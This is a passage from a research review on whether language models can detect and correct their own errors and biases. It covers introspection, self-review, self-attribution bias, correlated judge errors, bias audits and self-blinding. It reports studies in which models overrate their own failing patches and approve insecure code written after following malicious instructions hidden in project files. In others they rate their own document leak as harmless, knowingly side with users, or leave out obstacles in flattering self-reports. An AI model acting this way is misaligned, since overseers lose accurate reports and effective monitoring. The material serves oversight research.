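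Ferrara then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to report such changes. The fine-tuned model correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, although the alterations were new to it. The model already had the information but needed training to report it. Before that training, Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, but it was less confident after a real alteration, and its confidence separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647. For some errors, a model's confidence may therefore be more informative than its yes-or-no answer.

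Larger models do somewhat better on a related test. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told models that he might inject a thought, then added a pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection about 20% of the time, according to *Latent Introspection* (2026). In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), open models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Training also helps. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which light fine-tuning raised detection to as much as 95.5% and correct naming of the concept to 71.2%. However, injected patterns are artificial, and a model that learns to report them may still be unable to report that it has misread a bug.

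Asking a model about its state can also change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, from 0 to 9. They used probes to measure the same four states during the model's previous response and again at the start of its answer to the rating question. Even where the earlier state had a significant positive relation to the rating, it explained only 2.0% of the variation on average, compared with 13.6% for the later state. The rating question shifted the probe readings by about three standard deviations, and so did an unrelated question about the length of the last response.

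These states are very different from confidence in a patch, and the probes may partly track the mood of the text. But if confidence behaves similarly, a coding agent that answers "Are you sure?" may be reporting a state that the question produced rather than the one it was in when it wrote the patch. Martorell and Bianchi found no sign that larger models' ratings followed the earlier state more closely.

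### Describing tendencies learned in training

Models have shown more self-knowledge about tendencies that researchers trained into them. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two gambles, without describing it. The models then described themselves as inclined to take risks. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices, for example between flats, using randomly chosen weights for features such as natural light and quiet. The models could report roughly how much weight they gave each feature, and further training made their reports more accurate.

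General knowledge about AI assistants can't explain the second result, because the weights were random. So models can sometimes report facts about themselves that aren't in the conversation, which is more than Blandfort and Pawar found for most behaviour. But an outsider who studied the same training examples could work out the same tendencies, so this may not be privileged access. The tendencies were also strong and simple, and there was no obvious reason for the models to misreport them. A habit of leaving out obstacles makes a model look worse, and the flattering shift suggests that an accurate report of it would be harder to get.

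A signal learned from ordinary work may not mean the same thing in an unusual job such as the database move, though the forecasting probe gives some grounds for hope. On questions from two unfamiliar news sources, the probe's calibration error rose from 0.044 to 0.064 and 0.140, but the model's stated confidence did worse on both, at 0.089 and 0.178. The probe needed thousands of labelled forecasts to do this, and Ferrara's model needed hundreds of labelled examples before it could report a change. Even when a model contains information about its own errors, it may need an outside record to make that information usable.

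## Can a model judge its own work impartially?

A model with no special knowledge of its own errors might still find them by checking its work, as a writer does when proofreading. But a reviewer catches only the errors it doesn't share with the author. Suppose the coding agent's 100 patches, 30 of which fail, go to a reviewer that also misjudges 30% of patches. If the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the agent's, it catches 21 of the 30 failures and wrongly rejects 21 of the 70 working patches. If it makes the same errors as the agent, it approves all 100 patches, including the 30 that fail, although its accuracy is still 70%.

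When a model reviews its own work, the same weights produce the work and the review, so the two may contain very similar errors. Critics of self-correction conclude that a separate reviewer is needed. Defenders reply that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and that a separate model may miss the same errors.

### How the early gains disappeared

By 2023, several studies had reported large improvements when models reviewed their own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the usual cycle of answer, feedback and revision, with up to two rounds of review.

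In some of the earlier experiments, the researchers ended the review once the model's answer was correct, so a revision could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Under this procedure, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a test of common sense rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options on this test often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suspect that asking for a review led the model to pick a different one. On school maths problems, accuracy fell less after one round, from 75.9% to 75.1% for GPT-3.5 and from 95.5% to 91.5% for GPT-4.

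Some other gains from self-review came from a poor first prompt. An earlier study had reported that self-review raised the score from 44 to 67 on a task of writing a sentence with a list of required words. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without review, and self-review then lowered the score to 75.1.

Reviews also take computation that a developer could use in other ways. Three copies of one model debated their answers to the maths problems over two rounds, producing nine responses in total, and got 83.0% right. A majority vote over nine separate answers from the same model got 88.2% right.

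In their 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing evidence that prompted models could correct themselves on general tasks using only their own feedback. They found that self-correction does work when the answer is much easier to check than to produce, when a reliable outside source such as a code interpreter supplies the feedback, or when developers fine-tune the model to correct errors, often with more than 100,000 examples. Naming politicians born in New York meets the first condition, because the model can check each name separately.

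According to the survey, models mainly struggle to find their errors, and can usually improve an answer once they have reliable feedback. A model can also explain an error well after someone reveals it without being any better at avoiding it. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six models matched three short texts to their writers' ages and genders. One model had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence on its first attempts. After learning the right answers, it mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations.

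### Counting what a review fixes and spoils

A review pays off only if it fixes more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. If *a* is the share of answers that are right at first, *r* the share of wrong answers that the review fixes and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*

Suppose a review fixes 20% of failing patches and breaks 10% of working ones. The coding agent has 70 working patches and 30 failing ones, so the review fixes 6 and breaks 7. For a weaker agent with 30 working patches and 70 failing ones, it fixes 14 and breaks 3. A better agent therefore needs a reviewer that breaks a smaller share of working patches to see a net gain.

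In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Tianzhu Zhang (2026) counted these changes for 29 open models on yes-or-no reading questions, school maths and causal reasoning. The table gives three cases.

| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 17.4% | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | +25.5 points |
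| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, maths | 79.5% | 130 of 270 (48.1%) | 44 of 1,049 (4.2%) | +6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 89.3% | 122 of 349 (35.0%) | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) | −1.1 points |

The two Llama models fixed the same share of their errors. The smaller one changed a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its score still rose because it had so few right answers to begin with. This gain is probably a poor guide to what self-review can do. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Llama-2, an older but larger model, solved 62% of a sample from the same maths test, so the smaller model's initial score of 17.4% suggests that its first prompt was weak.

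Reviewing every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of the 28 on reading questions. In a separate test of five prompts on the reading questions, all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral prompt lowered it least, while prompts that more strongly encouraged changing the answer led models to abandon more right answers than they corrected wrong ones.

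Self-review works better on tasks where the model can check its answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several kinds of problem. One kind asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding the values is hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Mistral Large solved 34.6% of these problems at first and 65.0% after reviewing its answers. None of the five models changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected wrong answers on 12.75% of the questions and changed right answers to wrong ones on 13.25%.

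Stav and colleagues also had two AI judges rate how easy it was to verify answers to different kinds of reasoning problem. The easier the answers were to verify, the more the models tended to gain from a review (correlation 0.65). Where no answer is clearly right, a model may just replace its first idea. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell. Averaged over the models, reviews helped on every benchmark, a much better result than in 2023. But the researchers did not compare reviews with a majority vote or any other use of the same amount of computation, so that part of the earlier criticism remains unanswered.

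A developer can also try to limit revision to the answers that need it. Zhang trained classifiers, called gates, to decide from the first answer whether to ask for a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on reading questions, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the gate selected raised it to 86.0%. But on causal reasoning, Qwen3-Coder-30B gained 27.6 points when it revised every answer and nothing when it used the gate. Zhang treats these results as exploratory. Training the gates also requires labelled examples, so the method combines self-correction with an external corrector that decides when to use it.

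### Errors that models correct only for other people

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it, or because nothing prompts it to use that knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error in two places. A false claim such as "1 + 1 = 3" appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. If the model corrects only the error in the user's message, it had the knowledge but didn't use it on what looked like its own work.

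Tsui calls the difference a *blind spot* and measures it as 1 minus the ratio of the two success rates. If a model reaches the right answer in 60% of cases when the error is the user's and in 21% when the error is its own, the blind spot is 1 − 21/60, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training, which is strong evidence that the models already had the knowledge they needed. But every test item contained an error, so the experiment couldn't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

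Reasoning models, which developers usually train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes this to their training data. A typical example in ordinary fine-tuning data contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning-model text cut its blind spot by 76%. A model can therefore learn to correct itself from examples, without undergoing reinforcement learning itself.

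A model can become much better at correcting its errors with little change to its underlying knowledge. Qwen3-32B can run with or without reasoning on the same weights. When run without reasoning, it recovered from 4.5% of the errors placed in its replies, compared with 89.4% when run with reasoning. Adding "Wait" raised the recovery rate without reasoning from 4.5% to 79.3%.

The 64.5% figure probably overstates how many real errors a model could catch, because Tsui inserted the errors and many were easy to spot. When models saw errors they had actually made, presented as someone else's, they corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. In the remaining cases, the models may not have known the right answer, and presenting the error as someone else's would not help with that. The test also didn't ask the models to review anything. A model that continues past an error in its own reply might still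 notice it when a user asks for a check.

### Rating a patch in the same conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) define the bias as a model's tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. They tested ten models from three companies on tasks that included rating code and judging the risk of computer actions.

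In the coding test, a model wrote a patch for a real software problem and rated how likely the patch was to be correct. It gave the rating in the same response as the patch, in reply to a follow-up question, or in a *fresh context*, meaning a new conversation where the model saw the patch in the user's message rather than as its own earlier turn. The researchers then ran the software's tests to see which patches worked.

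GPT-5's ratings of its own patches had an AUROC of 0.99 when it gave them in a fresh context, 0.92 when it gave them in reply to a follow-up question, and 0.89 when it gave them in the same response as the patch. It therefore ranked a failing patch above a working one about 1% of the time in a fresh context and about 11% of the time in the same response. Most of the inflation was in the ratings of failing patches, which are the ones a reviewer needs to catch.

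The effect was sometimes much larger. In one test, models wrote insecure code after reading malicious instructions hidden in a project's files. They were five times as likely to approve the resulting patch when it was presented as their own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

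When Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before rating the harmfulness of finished code, its bias did not consistently decline. Tsui found that reasoning models have almost no blind spot, but that study measured whether a model recovers from an error while it is still working on the answer, rather than how it rates finished work. Reasoning training may teach a model to recheck its steps without making it a fairer judge of the result.

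A developer could easily miss this bias, because most tests of a monitor use work from other sources. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99, even in the formats that made GPT-5 less accurate about its own code. A developer who tested a monitor only on another model's patches might then use it to judge the monitor's own work and expect the same accuracy, though it does worse there.

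Starting a new conversation is an easy way to remove the advantage a model gives to its own work, but the model still has to be able to tell good code from bad. The reviewers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues also ran as separate agents, and they could barely tell working patches from failing ones on a harder set of software tasks.

### Why a label matters less than position

Merely telling a model that it wrote something has little effect on how it rates the work. Khullar and colleagues kept the patch in the user's message and changed only the description of its author. Each model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Similarly, in the judge study by Yin and colleagues, attributing Claude's verdict to another model made almost no difference. Only the wording varied in both comparisons, and Yin and colleagues did not test moving the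 verdict into the model's own earlier turn.

Position may matter more than a label because chat models learn to treat the user's and assistant's turns differently. In their training examples, the user asks and the assistant answers, rarely contradicting itself halfway through. The model has learned to continue text in the assistant's turn, whereas a label only states who wrote the text. Khullar and colleagues suggest that earlier output acts like a commitment that affects later judgement.

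Tsui found evidence for this in the activations of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The activations differed consistently depending on whether an error was in the user's turn or the assistant's. When Tsui shifted them towards the pattern for a user's error, the models corrected more of the errors in their own replies, even though the text was the same. A random shift of the same size generally had little effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work in another way.

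The studies differ on whether position alone is enough to bias a model. The models Tsui tested overlooked errors they had not written, as long as the errors appeared in their turn. In the coding tests by Khullar and colleagues, the bias was strong only when the model had written the patch, which suggests that the model also recognised its own work in some way. But position alone affected ratings in some of their computer-use tests, so the answer may depend on the task.

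These results also matter for confessions, which a model writes in the same conversation as its answer. Khullar and colleagues mention confessions as a design that presents the work as the model's own. Confession training rewards admissions, which could offset the bias, but Khullar and colleagues did not test a model trained this way.

### Outside reviewers with the same errors

Even in a fresh context, a model may prefer work that resembles its own. Khullar and colleagues summarise earlier research on this *self-preference*. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing and linked this ability to its preference for that writing. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) traced the preference to familiarity, because judge models gave higher scores to text they found easier to predict. A fresh context doesn't remove this cause, because the style of the text stays the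 same. Some self-preference is justified, though, because a strong model's answers may be better.

Using a different model as the reviewer may not solve the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so just counting how often models agree would make accurate ones look more alike than they are. The paper's measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

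Researchers had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%.

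*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model can overrate answers like its own without any favouritism. A judge with no answer key marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underestimated stronger models, whose right answers they sometimes marked wrong.

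Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues saw the trend across 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. If this trend continues, outside review will become less independent as models improve.

The trend also appears in much newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

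Correlation reduces how much evidence a panel of judges provides. With *n* judges and an average error correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. For the three leading models this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. The formula describes how much the votes overlap, and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the benchmark's answer key. When the key is wrong, accurate judges will all disagree with it on the same question and appear to fail together. This matters most for the best judges because they make few real mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that question difficulty did not explain much of the correlation between judges' errors, but their experiment does not identify the cause.

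Choosing a judge from another company added little independence. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open models was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the panel's value from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8.

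Small judges make different errors from large ones, but they also make more of them, so the more independent panel was not always more accurate. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the panel of GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

Even a different type of system may share a model's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. This overlap could come from shared training data, unclear grading rules or disagreement among the human raters, and the study could not separate these explanations.

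### What makes a reviewer independent

These findings weaken the case for outside review, but they don't make self-review equally good. A correlation of 0.56 still leaves many errors that one model makes and another doesn't. A different model also has no earlier turn of its own to bias its review. How much a different model helps depends on where the errors come from. Ashuach and colleagues found that models differ in which facts they recall but tend to get the same maths problems wrong, so a second model is more likely to correct a mistaken date than a flawed proof.

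Changing the context takes fewer resources than training and addresses a different problem. It removes the effect of the model seeing the work in its own turn, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Training taught the reasoning models to check their steps, but it did not stop them from overrating their finished work.

New information can expose an error that every available model would make. If a patch crashes when the programmer runs it, for instance, the crash doesn't depend on what any model expected. Self-correction therefore works when a reliable tool supplies the feedback, provided the tool can detect that kind of error. Tests may pass, for example, even though the agent guessed at the settings.

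In the case of the missing configuration file, the reviewer's access to information matters more than which company built the reviewer. A fresh copy of the same agent with the command log would review the work better than a stronger model from another company that saw only the patch and the summary.

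## What happens when the model cannot perceive its bias

A reviewer with the command log can find the missing configuration file because the evidence is all in one job. Other biases, like the coding agent's overconfidence, show up only across many jobs. Asking the model for a more honest report won't help much with these biases unless something else makes them visible.

### The conditions for correcting one's own bias

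*Cognitive debiasing 1* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) describes the steps that the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out in 1994 for avoiding "mental contamination", their term for bias in a judgement. The person has to notice the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust the judgement.

The hard part of correcting a bias is often knowing its size. Wilson and Brekke's survey of earlier experiments, quoted by Econlib (2010), found that warning people about a bias sometimes removed it, but in other studies people corrected too little, too much or not at all. For example, people who have just been thinking about kindness tend to rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. If they realise that something arbitrary put the idea in their heads, they often overcompensate and rate the stranger as less kind.

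Even people who know about a bias may fail to correct for it. *Cognitive debiasing 2*, a companion paper about medical diagnosis, warns that doctors may be unable to shake off a biased conviction. In an experiment reported in *How does explicit reliability guide choices*, participants knew that some of their sources were right only half the time. They accurately reported being influenced by these sources, but the influence continued. The influence didn't significantly reduce their accuracy, so they may have had little reason to resist it.

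A model can fail at each of these steps. The coding agent doesn't detect its overconfidence because it sees one patch at a time, and many of the missed confessions in OpenAI's tests involved mistakes that the model had not detected. An instruction or a training reward has to take the place of motivation to correct the bias. A warning that agents overstate their chances gives the direction of the error but not its size. Finally, the judge called a citation fabricated but didn't adjust its verdict. When a model rates its own work, self-attribution bias can also distort the adjustment.

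An external recalibrator needs only the direction and size of the bias, which it gets from labels. In the Platt map for the coding agent, the shift of −1.35 is negative because the agent is overconfident, and its magnitude sets the size of the correction. The map made no earlier judgement that could bias the correction. Someone still has to collect the labels, but they don't have to suspect overconfidence, because comparing stated confidence with outcomes would reveal an error in either direction.

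### The human bias blind spot

People are much better at noticing bias in others than in themselves. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight common biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75.

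Describing a bias to people who had just shown it did not remove the blind spot. Of 91 other students, 79 rated themselves as better than their peers on traits such as dependability and selfishness. After reading that most people overrate themselves in this way, only 19 of the 79 (24%) said that an objective measure would rate them less favourably, and some thought they had been too modest. Some of the 79 may really have been better than average, but a single student's ratings can't show which ones, because the bias is visible only across the group.

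In a third experiment, pairs of students took a test and received made-up scores, one high and one low. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score considered the test more valid than their partner did. Students in those pairs rated how much the scores had influenced these opinions, giving an average of 4.30 out of 7 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves.

*Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2007) traces the blind spot partly to introspection. People look inward for signs of bias, but bias tends to operate unconsciously, so they find none and conclude they are objective. The flattering shift in models' predictions about themselves looks similar, but it may come from training text or rewards for favourable self-descriptions.

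The blind spot did not extend to every fault. Students considered themselves at least as prone as their classmates to procrastinate and to underestimate how long a job would take. People eventually notice these faults because they miss deadlines. The coding agent usually gets no such feedback, because its conversation ends when it submits the patch and only the programmer sees any later failure.

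### A bias that appears only in comparison

Suppose a bank asks a model to recommend whether to approve or reject each of 200 loan applications. An auditor submits each application twice, changing only the applicant's name. The model recommends approving 124 (62%) under the first name and 108 (54%) under the second.

The recommendation stays the same for 172 applications. Another 22 are approved only under the first name, and six only under the second. Each recommendation looks reasonable on its own. The model cites the applicant's debts when it rejects an application and the steady income when it approves the same application under the other name. Both facts are in the file, and the case is close enough to justify either decision. The model processes the two versions separately, so rereading its reasoning would not reveal the problem.

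The auditor can use McNemar's test to check whether chance explains the difference. The test uses only the 28 applications whose outcome changed. If names had no systematic effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 6 would occur about 0.4% of the time. An eight-point gap between two separate groups of 200 applicants would be much weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce one that large about 10% of the time. Using the same applications twice gives stronger evidence because it removes the differences between applicants.

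This test needs no labels, because an applicant's name shouldn't change the answer, whatever the right answer is. That makes the test useful for loans, where labels are incomplete because the bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. But the test doesn't show whether 62%, 54% or some other approval rate is right.

### Varying one feature at a time

An auditor may not think to test names. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for biases that a model doesn't mention. A language model reads 30 sample applications, but none of the tested model's answers, and suggests features that might affect a decision. For each feature, the system writes two versions of an application, one that adds or emphasises the feature and one that removes it. Another model discards pairs that also differ in some other way, and this step eliminated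 42% of the suggested features.

The tested model then decides on both versions. The system applies McNemar's test to the decisions and checks the model's reasoning wherever its decision changed. It reports a feature as an unstated bias if the effect is statistically significant and the model cites the feature as a reason in no more than 30% of those cases. To save computation, it starts with a small sample and stops early if the evidence is already strong or unlikely to become so.

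The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In the loan test, they added one sentence about religious affiliation to 2,500 applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When its decision changed between versions of an application, it mentioned religion as a factor in only 12.4% of responses. It called one applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one version, and said in the other that good credit outweighed the same ratio.

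The system also found biases that earlier researchers had not looked for. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had a loan approval rate 4.4 percentage points higher when applications were written in a formal tone. In hiring, QwQ-32B favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages. "Bias" here means only that a feature shifts decisions, so someone still has to judge whether the feature is a legitimate reason for the shift.

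To measure how much the system missed, the researchers instructed a model to favour or penalise certain features without saying so. The system caught 85% of these biases and identified the direction of each one it caught. When the researchers told the model to state its bias openly, the system correctly listed none of the biases as unstated.

A model can keep a bias off this list by mentioning the feature and then dismissing it. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote about applicants' likely race or gender, sometimes adding that it was irrelevant, and the system counted such remarks as disclosure. The change in decisions is therefore better evidence of a feature's influence than the model's reasoning. Reasoning training didn't reduce the number of unstated biases on loans, where QwQ-32B had as many as a similar model without that training.

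This method uses one model to identify a feature that may be biasing decisions, then compares paired decisions to measure the bias's direction and size. It does not correct the bias, but a developer could use the result to write a warning, remove the feature from applications or adjust the approval threshold.

Searching for many biases also takes more data. To avoid false alarms, the system divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of features it tests. If the auditor tested 50 features on the 200 loans, the threshold would be 0.1%, and the name effect, with a p-value of 0.4%, would no longer be significant. Many real effects are also smaller than the eight points in the example. An effect of 3.7 points would produce a net difference of only about seven approvals in 200 applications.

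### Asking a copy that lacks the information

If the bank knows that names affect decisions, it can tell the model to ignore them. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested such instructions in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 65 yes-or-no questions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion, and varied the person's gender and race to make 520 prompts. They also wrote a version of each question that left out gender and race, which showed what the model would decide without that information.

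The table shows how far, on average, each model's answers were from its own blind answers, measured in log-odds of "yes". A difference of 1.34 would move a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Don't discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore race and gender" | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| "Decide as if you didn't know" | 5.46 | 9.24 |
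| Redacted version added to the conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from their blind ones. The instructions reduced some differences between groups but also changed the answers overall. For example, both models were more likely to say "yes" when told to ignore race and gender than when blind to them. A comparison between groups would miss this kind of shift because it affects everyone.

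In Christian and Mazor's solution, *self-blinding*, a fresh copy of the model answers the redacted question, and the original model sees that answer before making the final decision. With self-blinding, both models tested came closer to their blind answers than they did with no instruction, and neither kept a significant bias for or against any group.

The models were poor at arranging this themselves. When given a tool for consulting a copy but no instruction about bias, Qwen never used it and GPT-4.1 used it in 3% of cases. When told to ignore race and gender, they used it in 30% and 24% of cases, respectively, but often left in pronouns that revealed gender. In the successful test, the researchers wrote the redacted prompts.

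Self-blinding worked less well against *sycophancy*, the tendency to side with the user. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between flatmates about washing up, with both people's accounts in full. Versions of a dispute differed only in the order of the accounts and the labels "my side" and "their side". GPT-4.1's support for a position was 9.34 higher in log-odds when the position belonged to the user. Telling it not to be sycophantic reversed the bias, to 5.94 in favour of the other person. Like the people who overcompensated for thoughts of kindness, the model corrected in the right direction but went too far.

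For self-blinding, the researchers replaced the labels with random letters before consulting the copy. This reduced the bias far more than instructions did but didn't eliminate it. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor interpret this as evidence that the model was sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The model could also have failed to adjust, like the people who knew unreliable sources were influencing them. Either way, the bank could avoid the problem by using the copy's decision directly.

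Self-blinding combines the two remedies. Someone outside decides what to hide, a copy of the model supplies the missing comparison, and the original model makes the correction. This requires no labels, but someone has to know which information causes the bias. Removing an applicant's name also won't hide her gender if the application mentions a women's college. And some decisions are fairer when the decision-maker knows about a person's circumstances.

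### Showing the model its earlier answers

A model can sometimes correct a bias when it sees its previous answers. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked eight models the same question 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times within one conversation. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o chose 7 about 70% of the time in separate conversations, but chose each digit about 10% of the time within one conversation.

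The *B-score* of an answer is how often the model gives it in separate conversations minus how often it gives it within one conversation. The digit 7, for example, scores 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. A high score suggests a bias that the model can correct when it sees its past choices. On multiple-choice questions that asked for a random choice, GPT-4o gave its favourite answer 77% of the time in separate conversations but 29% within one, on average. On questions about its preferences, the rate fell only from 89% to 68%.

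The person running the test supplies only a record of the model's own answers, and the model makes the correction. But a model that always gives the same answer can score near zero either because it reliably produces the correct answer or because it has a bias that seeing its past answers doesn't change. When GPT-4o kept choosing Biden over Trump in a hypothetical vote, the researchers interpreted the zero score as a sign of a genuine preference. A user who wants a neutral model would consider that preference a bias and need the test to detect it.

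A high score can also mislead, because a model may treat a repeated question as a request for a different answer. On hard factual questions, GPT-4o's most common answer fell from 68% to 39% of responses when the question was repeated. The drop may reflect uncertainty, or only the repeated asking. Vo and colleagues still found that adding the score to other signals improved decisions about which answers to trust, by 2.9 percentage points on standard benchmarks and 9.3 on their own questions.

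### Giving the model a scored record

The coding agent can't learn from its past answers alone that it is right only 70% of the time when it says 90%, because those answers don't include the outcomes. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave models a record that included outcomes. Each model first played a game of 50 four-choice questions about common misconceptions, stating its confidence *c* in each answer. A correct answer scored 30 × log₂(4*c*), and a wrong one scored 30 × log₂(4(1 − *c*)/3).

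An answer given with 90% confidence therefore earned 55 points if right and lost 87 if wrong. A player who is right 70% of the time would average about 13 points per question by stating 90% and about 19 by stating 70%. The model then received the full record before each new question, including the correct answers, its running accuracy and average confidence, and a note such as "overconfident". The prompt also included an instruction to think step by step.

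Average expected calibration error across four models and three question sets fell by 58%, from 0.311 to 0.130. The separate results show that most of the improvement came from the step-by-step reasoning.

| Prompt | Calibration error (ECE) | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.311 | 63.5% | 0.641 |
| Record only | 0.279 | 62.6% | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 0.166 | 77.8% | 0.692 |
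| Both | 0.130 | 77.4% | 0.677 |

The record alone cut the error by about a tenth. Reasoning alone nearly halved it, largely by making more answers correct, which moved accuracy closer to the confidence the models already stated. Adding the record to the reasoning cut the remaining error by about a fifth but slightly reduced discrimination. The strongest model, o3-mini, started with an error of 0.101 and had little room for improvement.

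Fang and colleagues also tried a simpler score that adds *c* − 0.25 for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. This isn't a proper scoring rule, though they describe it as one. If the chance of being right is *q*, the expected score is (2*q* − 1)(*c* − 0.25), so anyone who is right more than half the time does best by stating the highest possible confidence. The records from this game worked almost as well, with a difference in calibration error of 0.011, so the models were probably responding to the visible gap between their confidence and accuracy rather than to the incentive in the score.

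The game's answer key is a set of labels, although the paper presents the method as needing no labelled calibration set. The key supplies the direction and approximate size of the bias, and the model makes the correction. A developer could instead use the same 50 labels to fit a Platt map, which would calculate the adjustment, but the study did not compare the two. The record may have an advantage when the questions change, since it came from one kind of question and still helped on others, including school maths.

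### When nobody has labels or suspects a bias

The hardest case is when the model can't perceive its bias, the overseer doesn't suspect it, and neither has labels. The main option is then consistency tests, which compare the model's reports with one another instead of with the truth.

Suppose that each numerical report equals the true value plus a bias. If two versions of a case have the same true value, subtracting one report from the other gives

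report A − report B = bias A − bias B

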